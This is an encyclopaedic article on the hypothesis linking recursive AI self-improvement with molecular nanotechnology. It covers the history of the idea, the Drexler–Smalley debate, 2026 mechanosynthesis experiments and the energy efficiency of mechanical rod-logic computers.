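# Self-improving AI combined with molecular nanotechnology

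## The hypothesis and the two technologies it joins

An AI that can rewrite only its own code is limited by its chips. If it could also design new chips and build them atom by atom, it would be limited only by physics. Since the 1980s, several writers have used this reasoning to link self-improving AI with molecular nanotechnology, the proposed use of molecular-scale machinery to build machines and other products to atomic specification. They argue that better AI would design better hardware, which would in turn run better AI. Each round would take less time than the one before, until people could no longer follow the changes.

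Neither technology exists in the form the hypothesis needs. Molecular nanotechnology is still a proposal, but AI systems already do part of the work of making their successors. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that Claude had generated more than 80% of the code merged into its codebases as of May 2026, although reviewing that code had become a bottleneck.

### Recursive self-improvement

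Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help produce more capable AI systems, which then do the same work better. It is roughly like a student learning how to study, who then learns everything faster, including better ways to study. But she can't change her brain, much as an AI that can only edit its software can't change its hardware.

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. If people designed it, it could design something better than itself, and its successor could repeat the step. Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion", which here means a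 rapid rise in AI capability, far past human level, driven by recursive self-improvement. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The idea is a little older than the 1965 paper. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments about machine intelligence, traces it to a 1959 text by Good and cites Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers".

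Good's reasoning shows that the next machine would be better, but not by how much or how soon. If each improvement is smaller than the last, or takes more effort to find, progress can stall well before an explosion. A runaway requires each improvement to lead to at least one more on average. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about self-improving AI since the 1990s, later restated the argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* as a question about the return on "cognitive reinvestment", in which an AI uses its intelligence to redesign itself. He also coined the term "seed AI" for a system that can change its own architecture as well as learn new content.

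Good's argument isn't restricted to software, since he wrote about machines designing machines. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently advanced goal-seeking system would tend to model its own operation and improve itself, because an improvement made now helps with every later step towards its goal, whatever that goal is. In a talk in November 2007, he said a self-improving system would have to model its programming language, its program, the logic it reasons with, and the hardware it runs on. Including hardware raises the question of whether the system could change it.

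### Molecular nanotechnology

The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed a way to address it. The EA Forum's encyclopaedia entry *Eric Drexler* lists a 1981 paper on molecular engineering in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* among his early work. Two books made the idea widely known, a popular one in 1986 and the technical *Nanosystems* some years later.

In his popular book *Engines of Creation*, Drexler divides technology into two styles. Bulk technology handles atoms in huge numbers at once. It includes chipping flint and, still, using light and chemicals to pattern silicon chips. By his count, a single transistor in 1986 held trillions of atoms. Molecular technology would handle atoms and molecules individually. Its production process, molecular manufacturing, would use programmed machines to place molecules where a design calls for them.

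Molecular nanotechnology would build things the way a person builds a model from plastic bricks, by putting each piece in a particular place. Two people who follow the same instructions end up with the same model. Ordinary chemistry is more like shaking the box of bricks. Shaking sometimes works, and Drexler describes how biologists mixed the parts of a virus in a test tube and got working viruses. But it works only when the parts have shapes and sticky patches that fit together. Suppose a rounded molecule has a hundred hydrogen atoms on its surface and a chemist wants to replace only the one "five up and three across" from a certain bump. Stirring in a reagent will seldom do it, because nothing directs the small molecules drifting in the liquid to that spot.

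Drexler's solution is the assembler, a proposed molecular machine that positions reactive molecules to build structures, possibly including copies of itself. It would grip the workpiece, bring a small molecule to the chosen spot and hold it there until a bond forms. Chemists call this mechanosynthesis, because a mechanical device brings the reacting parts together instead of random motion in solution. As Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle explain in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the machine could also supply energy by pushing, to drive reactions that would not otherwise happen.

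Every living cell contains ribosomes, which read a strand of RNA and join amino acids in the order it specifies. Drexler takes them as proof that molecular machines can follow a program and build complex molecules. But ribosomes build only proteins, which stop working when they dry out, freeze or cook. He therefore proposed that engineers first design new proteins, then use protein machines to build the assemblers, which would be tougher machines made of ceramic, metal or diamond. He compares this with the way people used metal tools to make better metal tools, and computers to design better computers. Manufacturing has thus long had a self-improving loop that includes people.

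People often misunderstand both the term "nanotechnology" and Drexler's claims about assemblers. Much of what is now called nanotechnology, such as fine powders and coatings, involves no assemblers. Freitas and Merkle point out that Drexler states outright in *Engines of Creation* that assemblers could not build everything that could exist, and that he uses the phrase "universal assembler" only as a section heading.

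### How the two ideas met

Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* brought the two technologies together. In a passage on "nanocomputers", engineers use assemblers to build circuits in three dimensions and with atomic precision, where existing methods make them flat and imperfect. Drexler also expected computing to help nanotechnology, with advances in computer-aided design speeding up the development of molecular tools. In his foreword, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky extended the idea to AI, writing that once people had learned to make such tiny parts, they could build intelligent machines from trillions of processors working in parallel. A year later, the home-computer magazine COMPUTE! (1987) presented the two ideas together, describing machines that transform a solar system in days and artificial thinking too deep and fast for humans to understand.

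In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge treated superhuman intelligence as central. He listed four routes to it and noted that three depend largely on better computer hardware. He credited Drexler with "spectacular insight" into how far technology could go, but thought that technological abundance without superhuman minds would never amount to the Singularity, his term for a point past which existing models of the world stop working. He also described how the Singularity might fail to happen. Chips would improve until their designs became too complex for people, nobody would manage to automate the design work, and hardware progress would level off. This scenario already contains half of the loop, because progress in hardware depends on progress in machine intelligence.

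During the 1990s the discussion moved to the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of enthusiasts for technologies that would transform human beings. Eliezer Yudkowsky (1996) set out the hardware loop there in *Nanotechnology*, a message telling someone who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine that it was only the beginning. He wrote that computing power doubles every eighteen months, but that once computers do the research, it doubles every eighteen *subjective* months, meaning months as the researchers experience them. If the researchers run on the chips they are improving, the first doubling takes eighteen calendar months, the next nine, the next four and a half, and the whole infinite series takes three years. With the brain at 10^17 operations a second and the computers of 1996 at 10^12, closing the gap would take about seventeen doublings, or twenty-five years, so the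 series would end around 2025. Yudkowsky called the argument "totally implausible", because a dish of bacteria does not grow to outweigh the world in four days, but he also thought it too pessimistic, because bacteria cannot think.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the pairing to a mass readership in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He treats genetics, nanotechnology and human-level AI as "three overlapping revolutions", and he expects three-dimensional molecular computing to replace the flat silicon chip. Kurzweil extends existing trends along a smooth curve, whereas Good expected a break in the trend once machines did the designing. Yudkowsky complained in 2007 that people were conflating these ideas under the word "singularity" even though they are incompatible.

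Omohundro stated the joint hypothesis most plainly in a 2007 talk at a meeting of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology. He asked the audience to design the year 2030, assuming both technologies existed by then. He argued that whichever arrived first would probably bring the other within a few years. If nanotechnology came first, it would supply computers so powerful that programmers could achieve AI by brute force, for instance by simulating a human brain directly. If AI came first, it would remove the last obstacles to nanotechnology. He supported this argument with figures from *Nanosystems* for the size, speed and cost of the machines.

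AI has advanced a very long way on conventional chips, without assemblers, so the claim about what happens when nanotechnology comes first has lost most of its practical interest. The claim that AI would lead to nanotechnology is still relevant.

Some of the predicted dates have passed. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, and none was. Yudkowsky's date for infinite computing power, 2025, has also passed without it. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and Drexler estimated in 1986 that assemblers would take ten to fifty years, so neither period has ended. A missed date is evidence against the trend used to predict it, but much weaker evidence against the mechanism, which could be sound and start later.

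### Who holds it and who rejects it

Kurzweil still does, and in 2024 he repeated his forecasts of human-level AI by 2029 and a singularity by 2045. Several heads of AI companies now speak of a singularity too. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that the singularity had begun that year. Such statements concern AI, and a person can accept them in full and still think that assemblers are a fantasy. Drexler's research has meanwhile turned towards AI risk. He developed an approach he calls Comprehensive AI Services, which treats advanced AI as a collection of specialised services rather than one agent rewriting itself.

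Opponents usually dispute one half of the hypothesis or the other. The chemists Richard Smalley and George Whitesides rejected Drexler's machines as bad science, and Smalley publicly debated him. Doubters on the AI side have included Gordon Moore, after whom Moore's law is named, and Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft. In a 2017 survey, researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences rated how likely the intelligence explosion argument was to be broadly correct. Of those who replied, 29% chose "likely" or "quite likely", 21% "about even", and 50% "unlikely" or "quite unlikely". The survey predates large language models, and opinion may well have shifted since.

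Jeff Hawkins, a computer designer who turned to brain research, argues that a self-improving system will run into limits on how big and fast computers can be, so it would end up in the same place as ordinary progress, only somewhat sooner. The usual answer to the point about limits is that molecular nanotechnology would move them a long way out, though it would not remove them. Hawkins could therefore accept everything in Drexler's book and still hold that growth must level off. The disagreement would then be about how much happens before that point.

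### The argument in six premises

None of these writers sets the hypothesis out as a formal argument. Put in order, it needs six claims.

1. Molecular manufacturing is possible: programmed machines can place molecules to a design, reliably enough to make useful products.
2. It would make far better computers than existing chip factories can.
3. It would let people or machines redesign matter nearly as fast as software, so that little time passed between finishing a design and having the object.
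4. An advanced AI could develop the technology quickly, without decades of laboratory work.
5. The hardware and software loops would compound. A feedback loop here is a cycle in which better AI improves an input to AI development, which yields better AI again; each of the two loops would speed up the other.
6. The resulting change would outrun human comprehension.

Premises 1 to 3 concern physics and engineering. Their truth doesn't depend on whether anyone builds an advanced AI, and calculation, simulation and laboratory work can test them. Premises 4 and 5 concern the returns to intelligence, meaning how much more a better mind achieves when some of the work is waiting for experiments to finish. The evidence on these two is less direct and comes from the record of AI in science and from economic models. Premise 6 concerns people, and depends on what counts as understanding and what help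 people have with it.

An argument with this many premises is less likely to hold than any one of them. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about 26%. But that figure applies only to this route. An intelligence explosion on conventional chips would need none of the first three premises and could leave people just as far behind.

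The consequences also depend on which premise is false. If molecular manufacturing is impossible, the hypothesis fails, though AI might still improve itself. If it is possible but slow to retool, an AI would get one very large increase in computing power and then wait a long time for the next. If AI cannot speed up its development, people might still achieve it over several decades, with time to adjust at each stage. If the two loops do not compound, the gains could be enormous but still level off.

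## Whether molecular manufacturing is possible

No known law of physics forbids molecular manufacturing, and experimenters have now performed its basic operation, using mechanical force to bond a few chosen atoms to a chosen spot. Premise 1 is therefore better supported than it was a few years ago. But nobody has combined such operations into a machine that makes anything useful, and the work so far is still very far from a factory.

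### Three things called nanotechnology

Drexler proposed stiff machinery, with gears, bearings and conveyors made of diamond-like material and sealed in a vacuum. Living cells use soft machinery made of proteins and nucleic acids, which works in water and relies on the random jostling of molecules to bring parts together. Chemists and biologists now build soft machines too. Most commercial nanotechnology, such as powders and coatings, is ordinary material with very small features, not machinery.

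Progress in one of these fields is often weak evidence about the others. A better coating tells an engineer nothing about molecular gears. Ribosomes show that a molecular machine can follow a program, but not that a rigid one would run in a vacuum. Even "diamondoid", the usual name for the material of the stiff machines, is ambiguous. To most chemists it means a family of cage-shaped hydrocarbons, of which adamantane is the simplest. As titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, points out, advocates of molecular manufacturing also use it for any stiff, strongly bonded solid, including sapphire. (titotal is the pen name of a computational physicist who works on nanoscale simulations.)

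### How mechanosynthesis would work

The tool in mechanosynthesis is a molecule with one reactive end. It would go through the same cycle for every piece it adds:

1. The tool holds a reactive fragment, such as a pair of carbon atoms, by a chemical bond.
2. A positioning device moves the tool to the target site and keeps it there.
3. The device pushes the fragment against the site until a new bond forms.
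4. The device pulls the tool back, and the fragment stays behind.
5. The tool picks up another fragment.

The vacuum is there to prevent anything else from reacting with the binding site before the right molecule arrives. Working papers for a technology roadmap from the Foresight Institute (2007) list this protection as a requirement, along with a free binding site and a way to deliver the right molecule.

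Heat makes the positioning difficult, because every part of the machine vibrates. For a tool held by something springy, the typical size of the wobble in any one direction is

σ = √(k_B T / s)

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and s is the stiffness of the support. At room temperature, a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre gives a wobble of about 0.02 nanometres. Neighbouring sites on a diamond surface are about 0.25 nanometres apart, so the tool would have to stray by six times its typical wobble to end up nearer the wrong site, and it would almost never do so. With a tenth of the stiffness, the same error is only two typical wobbles away and would happen about one time in twenty. This is why Drexler wanted diamond, one of the stiffest materials there is. Cooling helps as well. At 4 kelvin, close to absolute zero, the formula gives about a ninth of the wobble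 at room temperature.

Releasing atoms after placing them is harder than it sounds. titotal compares it to laying bricks by gluing a hand to each brick, gluing the brick to the wall, and then ripping the hand away, which may pull the brick off too. One simulation that titotal describes tested a tool meant to leave a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. Pulling the tool off took about 5 electronvolts, roughly the strength of a strong chemical bond, and tearing the carbon pair back off the surface took less energy than leaving it there. The simulated transfer failed four times out of five when germanium atoms held the pair, and every time when silicon atoms did. In a later, more detailed simulation, the germanium tool succeeded every time, but titotal found that result hard to believe.

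### Exploratory engineering and the 2006 review

Nobody could build the tools for molecular manufacturing when Drexler published *Nanosystems* in 1992, so he used a method he calls exploratory engineering. An exploratory engineer studies designs that physical law permits but current tools can't make, chooses ones that are easy to analyse, and leaves wide margins where the numbers are uncertain. This analysis can show that a device would work, but not how to develop the tools to build it, how long that would take or what it would cost.

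Drexler has compared this work to studies of spaceflight before Sputnik. The comparison is partly fair, since sound calculations about rockets did come decades before the rockets. But the method gives a reliable minimum only if the margins are wide enough, which is hard to check for machines that nobody has built.

In 2003 the US Congress ordered a study of whether molecular self-assembly, in which parts join as they drift together with no machine placing them, could work as a manufacturing method. The committee widened the study to include the kind of factory Drexler had described. In the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of the review *A Matter of Size*, the committee found that self-assembly already worked for materials and for devices of moderate complexity. It accepted that the technical arguments for Drexler's factories use established science,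 but noted that experiments had not demonstrated many of the key ideas.

The committee concluded that the range of reactions such systems could eventually perform, their error rates, their speed and their energy efficiency "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It said that people could calculate in theory how perfect and complex the products might be, but could not predict this "with confidence". It also could not tell which line of research would be best, and it recommended funding researchers who could test the theory with experiments.

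The National Academies report neither endorses molecular manufacturing nor finds it impossible, although people sometimes cite it as ruling the technology out. The Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* welcomed it as "quite good compared to previous reports out of DC". The committee likened Drexler's visionary engineering to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 analysis of space rockets, which came 54 years before a rocket put a satellite in orbit, and to modern studies of space elevators, which nobody has built.

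### Smalley's fingers

The best-known attack on assemblers came from Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who led the push for a national nanotechnology programme in the United States. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers", as quoted in the Foresight Institute's reply. Several atoms take part in any reaction, and he assumed that an assembler would need a finger to control each one. He said that fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit into the space together, and too sticky to release the atoms that bonded to them.

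Drexler replied to Smalley in an open letter, which led to a published exchange between them. Baum (2003) introduced it for *Chemical & Engineering News* in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler wrote that his proposals had never included a separate finger for every atom. He argued that a machine needs to hold only the molecule, because each atom in it is already bonded to its neighbours. Enzymes and ribosomes also work without such fingers.

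This answers the "fat fingers" objection. The "sticky fingers" objection raises a real difficulty, because the tool bonds to its load and has to release it. But the difficulty depends on the particular bonds involved, and a chemist can try to choose a tool whose bond to the load breaks before the load's bond to the product.

Smalley then agreed that an enzyme-like tool could do precise chemistry, but said that enzymes work only in water and so cannot make a silicon crystal, steel or copper. Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring dry molecules together, and would prevent most side reactions by keeping apart molecules that weren't meant to react. Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, but usually not the one you want, because the atoms have to follow a particular path and a robot arm controls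 only a few of their possible motions. He wrote that he had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

Evidence contradicts Smalley's claim that precise chemistry needs a liquid. The National Research Council committee pointed out in 2006 that the protein complex that makes oxygen in photosynthesis does not operate in a watery environment. The 2026 experiments achieved precise chemistry in a vacuum without an enzyme. His claim about the short list of reactions is still unresolved. It matters more because an assembler that could perform only three or four reactions would be of little use for building computers.

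### Friction, heat and unstable surfaces

The physicist Richard Jones examined Drexler's calculations in more detail. In 2005 he published *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology* on his blog, *Soft Machines*, and framed each objection as a research question.

Jones's first objection concerns surfaces. Atoms at a clean surface usually shift from the positions a simple model predicts and form new bonds, which physicists call reconstruction. A gear a few nanometres across has a lot of surface for its size, and its bonds may also be under strain. Experimenters have found that some small diamond clusters form an outer layer of graphite-like carbon. One answer is that a part doesn't need to be in its most stable form, as long as it changes very slowly. Diamond, for example, is less stable than graphite at ordinary pressure but changes too slowly for this to matter in jewellery. Jones accepted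 that such parts might exist, but he wanted calculations, for each design, of how much energy it would take to set off the change.

Jones thought that *Nanosystems* set out the right theory of thermal motion and showed that a tool's tip could stay within an atom's width of its target. But the book applies the theory to only one device, the positioning arm. In a complete machine, the supports would shake as well as the moving parts. He asked for simulations of whole mechanisms in which no part is held artificially fixed.

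Jones was most critical about friction. He said the friction estimates in *Nanosystems* were "much too low" where they could be compared with detailed simulations. The machines would have very large internal surfaces and run at high power, so even modest friction could heat them, and heat would make the surfaces more likely to rearrange. Freitas and Merkle had already answered a different critic, who warned that such small moving parts would rub and stick. They wrote in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that designers had not simply shrunk ordinary gears, but had known about friction and sticking for decades and had studied parts mathematically and by simulation. That answers the charge that designers overlooked these problems, but not Jones's later complaint that the friction estimates were too low. If friction is higher than Drexler estimated, the machines might still work at lower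 speeds, which would weaken premise 3 more than premise 1.

Jones also noted that the motor existed only in outline, and that a sealed factory must let in raw materials while keeping out almost every molecule of water and oxygen. The pumps in cell membranes are far less selective than that. One reader suggested using industrial purification methods.

A deeper disagreement is about what engineers should learn from biology. As Jones described it in *The future of nanotechnology* (2004), Drexler's reasoning was that evolution works by blind trial and error with soft, unpromising materials, so engineers with the best materials should be able to do much better. Jones instead thinks that cells work well because their machines are flexible and make use of random motion, so a rigid copy would lose what makes them work.

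Jones said that if he had to referee a $50 million proposal to develop the technology, he would turn it down but offer $2 million for preliminary studies. He also rightly called a fifteen-year timeline "simply not credible". Freitas and Merkle's group, the Nanofactory Collaboration, welcomed his criticisms and added them to its own list of unsolved technical problems.

### What laboratories built before 2025

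In 1990, IBM researchers spelled out the company's initials by sliding xenon atoms across a surface with the tip of a microscope. Placing metal atoms on smooth metal is similarly easy, according to the National Research Council, but the bonds are weak and the structures last only at very low temperatures. Strongly bonded atoms are harder to manipulate, but in the 1990s a group at the University of Illinois learned to knock chosen hydrogen atoms off a silicon surface with an electric current. In 2004, Australian scientists used the method to put single phosphorus atoms at chosen places in a silicon crystal.

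Those silicon experiments relied largely on electric current, but mechanosynthesis needs mechanical force. An atomic force microscope is useful for this because it measures the force between a tip and a surface. In 2003, Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues used one to move selected silicon atoms on a silicon surface with mechanical force alone, a result that titotal mentions alongside IBM's xenon letters. In 2008, Yoshiaki Sugimoto and colleagues made complex patterns by swapping atoms between the tip and the surface. These experiments showed that mechanical force can move single atoms held by strong bonds, but they did not build a new molecule piece by piece.

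The Nanofactory Collaboration tried to develop molecular manufacturing with diamond. It planned to finish the first three of its four stages by 2023, including large-scale parallel assembly, and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. According to titotal, all of its listed publications were theoretical or computational, and only one experimental team joined. That team's leader, Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, told titotal that ten months of work on diamond had produced only "a few, poorly resolved" images. The main problem was that the microscope tip became blunt. On silicon, an experimenter can restore the tip by pressing it into the surface. Diamond is too hard for this, so the team had to move the tip to a metal sample to repair it, then move it back. The team switched to silicon and made a tiny mechanical device that could be flipped between two states, without depositing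 any atoms.

Researchers made much more progress with soft machinery. Chemists won a Nobel Prize in 2016 for molecular lifts, muscles and axles. A British team built a molecular arm that picks up a molecule, carries it to another position and releases it, all in response to chemical signals such as changes in acidity. In DNA origami, strands of DNA fold themselves into designed shapes, including cubes, spheres and flasks. One team used a DNA device against tumours in mice. By 2006, protein engineers had already redesigned natural proteins to bind explosives and modified a rotary motor protein so that zinc switches it off.

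These programmable molecular machines need liquid around them. Some can place molecules, but none has built a part of a stiff machine. Drexler would prefer to use such soft machines to build the first stiff ones. Jones could not see how anyone would cross between "two completely incompatible environments". titotal asks why a wobbly biological arm would hold a tool any better than a computer-controlled microscope does.

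### Carbon on silicon in 2026

The strongest evidence for premise 1 has since come from the microscope route, in work by CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. Freitas and Merkle are among the co-authors. A scanning tunnelling microscope normally maps a surface by moving a sharp tip over it and measuring a tiny electric current across the gap. CBN reverses this arrangement by moving a flat silicon chip over a surface dotted with upright molecules. Each molecule acts as a sharp tip for imaging the chip and also carries the atoms used to build on it.

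The tool molecule has three legs supporting an adamantane cage. A germanium atom at the top of the cage holds a pair of carbon atoms, and an iodine atom caps the pair so that it cannot react too early. The failed diamond project had simulated the same basic idea, with a carbon pair held by germanium in a diamond-like cage, so that theoretical work may have been more useful than it seemed in 2023.

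*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure, which was carried out at 4 kelvin. A layer of hydrogen covers the chip and keeps it from reacting. Voltage pulses remove two hydrogen atoms at the chosen site, leaving two silicon atoms free to bond. Away from the site, the experimenters raise the voltage to strip the iodine from a tool. They line the tool up with the site and set the voltage to zero, so that only mechanical motion drives the reaction. Then they repeatedly bring the two surfaces together and separate them, going 50 picometres closer each time (less than half the length of the carbon pair) and taking an image after each approach. A change in the image shows that the tool has lost its carbon. The experimenters then use a fresh tool to image the result.

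The team placed the first carbon pair where it intended in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%, and added a second pair next to it in 71 of 73. The team also made chains of four carbon atoms by bonding new pairs to pairs already in place. This worked in 45 of 49 attempts for the first chain and 27 of 32 for a second chain beside it. The largest pattern was an X made of nine pairs. Single pairs stayed intact for days to weeks at 4 kelvin.

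Theory alone had not settled whether the tool would release the carbon. The calculated strength of the carbon-germanium bond is 5.200 electronvolts, slightly more than the 5.139 of the carbon-silicon bond, but the difference is too small to predict which would break. In practice, the germanium bond nearly always broke, leaving the carbon attached to the silicon. The result favours Drexler's side, but it also supports the committee's insistence on experiments.

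A companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), describes using the same tool on bare silicon, without the hydrogen layer. The tool left its carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts, or 54%, and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. So how the site is prepared matters a great deal, which is close to Smalley's point that pushing molecules together is not enough. The team then replaced the tool's germanium atom with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more tightly, and shortened the legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in 63 of 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and 100 of 100 at 77 kelvin. Even with no failures in 163 attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as about 2%.

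The team used this tool to carve an L shape about ten atoms in size. One attempt left an unwanted silicon atom loose on the surface, and they removed it with the same process, which is a simple form of error correction. They also saw the reconstruction that Jones had warned about. When they used the germanium tool to remove silicon atoms from neighbouring rows, the atoms left behind sometimes moved and paired up by themselves.

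Both papers are preprints, and all the results come from one company that wants to sell the technology. Blue and colleagues say the underlying data are not public because they are the company's intellectual property. The team identified its products by comparing microscope images with simulated ones. One feature predicted for the four-carbon chain did not appear in the image, which Cowie and colleagues attribute to limited resolution. They have several other lines of evidence, including a change in the tool's own image when it gives up its carbon, so the basic result is probably right. Replication by an outside laboratory would make it much more secure.

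### How far this is from an assembler

CBN has shown the first four steps of the mechanosynthesis cycle, but not the fifth, which is reloading the tool. Each tool molecule transfers its one pair of carbon atoms and is then used up, so the experimenters move on to another. An assembler would have to reload its tools thousands or millions of times.

Errors also add up. If each placement succeeds 93% of the time, a structure that needs 100 placements comes out perfect about once in 1,400 attempts. A structure with a million placements would need an error rate below one in a million to have an even chance of being perfect. Drexler predicted in 2003 that well-chosen reactions would be as reliable as digital switching in a computer and would run at a million steps a second or more. The 2026 experiments fall far short of both the reliability and the speed he predicted, though they were designed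 to show that the reactions work, not to run fast. Correcting mistakes during construction would make a much higher error rate acceptable, as long as the machine could detect them.

The products are also very simple. They are carbon pairs and short chains on a silicon surface, and small pits in that surface. None is a solid three-dimensional part, let alone a moving one. The list of reactions is still short, as Smalley expected: removing hydrogen, removing silicon, and adding carbon pairs to silicon or to other carbon pairs. By comparison, the Nanofactory Collaboration defines a nanofactory as a system that takes in simple molecules such as propane, builds large products to atomic precision, and might fit on a desktop.

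Large products would also need an enormous number of tools. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^22 atoms, so a single tool placing a million pairs of atoms a second would take roughly 800 million years to assemble one gram. Molecular manufacturing on a useful scale therefore depends on tools that can make more tools, but nobody has used mechanosynthesis to make even one part of a tool.

In 2023, titotal guessed that Drexler's kind of nanotechnology would take at least 60 years at the current rate of research, if it came at all. One reason was that nobody had managed to deposit even a few carbon atoms on diamond. CBN has now deposited them on silicon, an easier surface, so that reason is somewhat weaker. The others still apply, including the need to build a proper three-dimensional structure without the tool getting stuck, to harvest raw material and to supply power.

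## What computers built atom by atom could do

Computers are the most important product for the hypothesis because the AI would run on them. In theory, Drexler's design would use thousands of times less energy per operation than a recent AI chip, but it would carry out sequential steps no faster than an ordinary laptop. Premise 2 is therefore strong as a claim about efficiency but much weaker as a claim about the speed of thought.

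### Computing with sliding rods

Rod logic, Drexler's scheme for a mechanical computer, replaces electrical signals with sliding rods about a nanometre wide. The rods have knobs and cross at right angles. When one rod slides, its knob can move into a second rod's path and block it, or move out of the way and free it.

A rod that has slid forward can represent 1, and a rod that has stayed put can represent 0. Two input rods cross an output rod, and if either input slides, it puts a knob in the output rod's way. A clock mechanism then pushes on the output rod, which moves only if both inputs have stayed put. The output is therefore 1 only when both inputs are 0, which makes the device a NOR gate. As Freitas (1999) explains in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, enough NOR gates can carry out any logical function.

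Drexler discussed computers in his 1991 doctoral thesis at MIT, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation*, which Marvin Minsky supervised, and in a chapter of *Nanosystems* a year later. He designed them with moving parts instead of electronics because moving parts are easier to analyse at this scale, so Omohundro treats the design as a lower bound on what the technology could do.

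The standard example is a processor with a million gates, 10,000 one-bit memory cells called registers, and a flywheel to even out the energy supply. It would fit in a cube 400 nanometres on a side, about a two-hundredth of the width of a human hair, and would run on 60 nanowatts.

### The energy cost of one operation

Omohundro and Freitas both call this a gigaflop machine, meaning that it would do a billion floating-point operations a second. Floating-point arithmetic handles very large numbers and fractions, and takes more work than adding two whole numbers. Drexler counted instructions instead. With a clock running at about a gigahertz, the processor would carry out roughly one simple instruction per tick. A floating-point multiplication could take several ticks, so "gigaflop" is a generous label.

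At 60 nanowatts and a billion instructions a second, the rod processor would use 6 × 10^-17 joules per instruction. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, does about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and draws up to 700 watts, which is 7 × 10^-13 joules per operation, or about 12,000 times as much. Newer chips narrow the gap, partly by working with shorter numbers.

This comparison is accurate only to within about a factor of ten. One instruction may do less work than a 16-bit multiplication. The H100's power figure also includes its 80 gigabytes of memory, while the rod processor has little memory beyond its registers.

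A kilowatt would run about 1.7 × 10^10 rod processors, which would fill one cubic millimetre if packed solid. In 2007 Omohundro said that such a machine, spread out to the size of a sugar cube to let it cool, would be more powerful than all the computers in the world combined. It would match roughly 17,000 H100s, and the largest AI companies now have many more than that.

### Landauer's limit

Physics sets a minimum cost for erasing information. Landauer's limit is the least energy that erasing one bit must cost at a given temperature:

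E = k_B T ln 2

At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

Freitas describes a simplified version of Drexler's register that shows where the heat comes from. A ball sits in one of two compartments, left for 0 and right for 1, with a barrier between them. To erase the bit, the machine lowers the barrier, and the ball wanders through both compartments. A rod then pushes it into the left one. The ball ends up there wherever it started, so its final position doesn't reveal what the register held before. Squeezing the ball into half the space takes work, as compressing a gas does, and the work turns into heat.

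One instruction on the rod processor would use about as much energy as the minimum needed to erase 21,000 bits. A processor overwrites a lot of information at every tick. If this one reset all 10,000 registers once per instruction, the erasing alone would use at least 2.9 × 10^-17 joules, about half of the total. Better bearings couldn't reduce the energy used for erasing.

The gates use much less energy. Freitas gives 1.3 × 10^-23 joules per gate per cycle, which is less than 1/200 of Landauer's limit. This is possible because the limit applies to erasing information, and the gates don't erase any. After each step, the rods slide back the way they came, and the machine recovers most of the energy that moved them and loses the rest to friction.

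In a 1989 online message, *Energy dissipation per gate operation of 10^-24 joules*, Merkle estimated that rod logic would lose about 10^-21 joules per operation, nearly eighty times Freitas's later figure. Nobody had built a rod logic gate in the meantime, so the change came from analysis alone.

### Computing without erasing

A whole computer could get below the limit if it never erased anything. It would need reversible gates, whose inputs can always be worked out from their outputs. A NOR gate isn't reversible, because an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. A Fredkin gate, which has three inputs and three outputs, is reversible. If the first input is 1, it swaps the other two, and a second Fredkin gate would swap them back.

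A reversible computer would work out an answer, save a copy, and then run the calculation backwards to clear its working memory. It would have to use energy for erasure only to erase the saved answer once nobody needed it. This method would take about twice as many steps and need more memory for intermediate results.

*Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints* (Merkle, Freitas and colleagues, 2018) proposes a mechanical computer suited to this, with no sliding rods. Its basic part, the lock, consists of two hinged frames joined by a stiff link. Either frame can lean to the right, but once one leans, the angle of the link stops the other from moving. A second part, the balance, works like a pair of kitchen scales pushed from the middle. If a lock holds one end still, the other end has to move. Together, locks and balances can form memory and every standard logic gate,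 including the Fredkin gate.

At 100 million cycles a second, each molecular joint would lose about 2.4 × 10^-27 joules to friction, and a complete lock would lose about ten times that.

| Event | Energy (joules) |
|---|---|
| One 16-bit operation on an H100 | 7 × 10^-13 |
| One instruction on the rod processor | 6 × 10^-17 |
| Erasing one bit at room temperature | 2.9 × 10^-21 |
| One rod-logic gate, one cycle | 1.3 × 10^-23 |
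| One lock made of links and joints | about 2 × 10^-26 |

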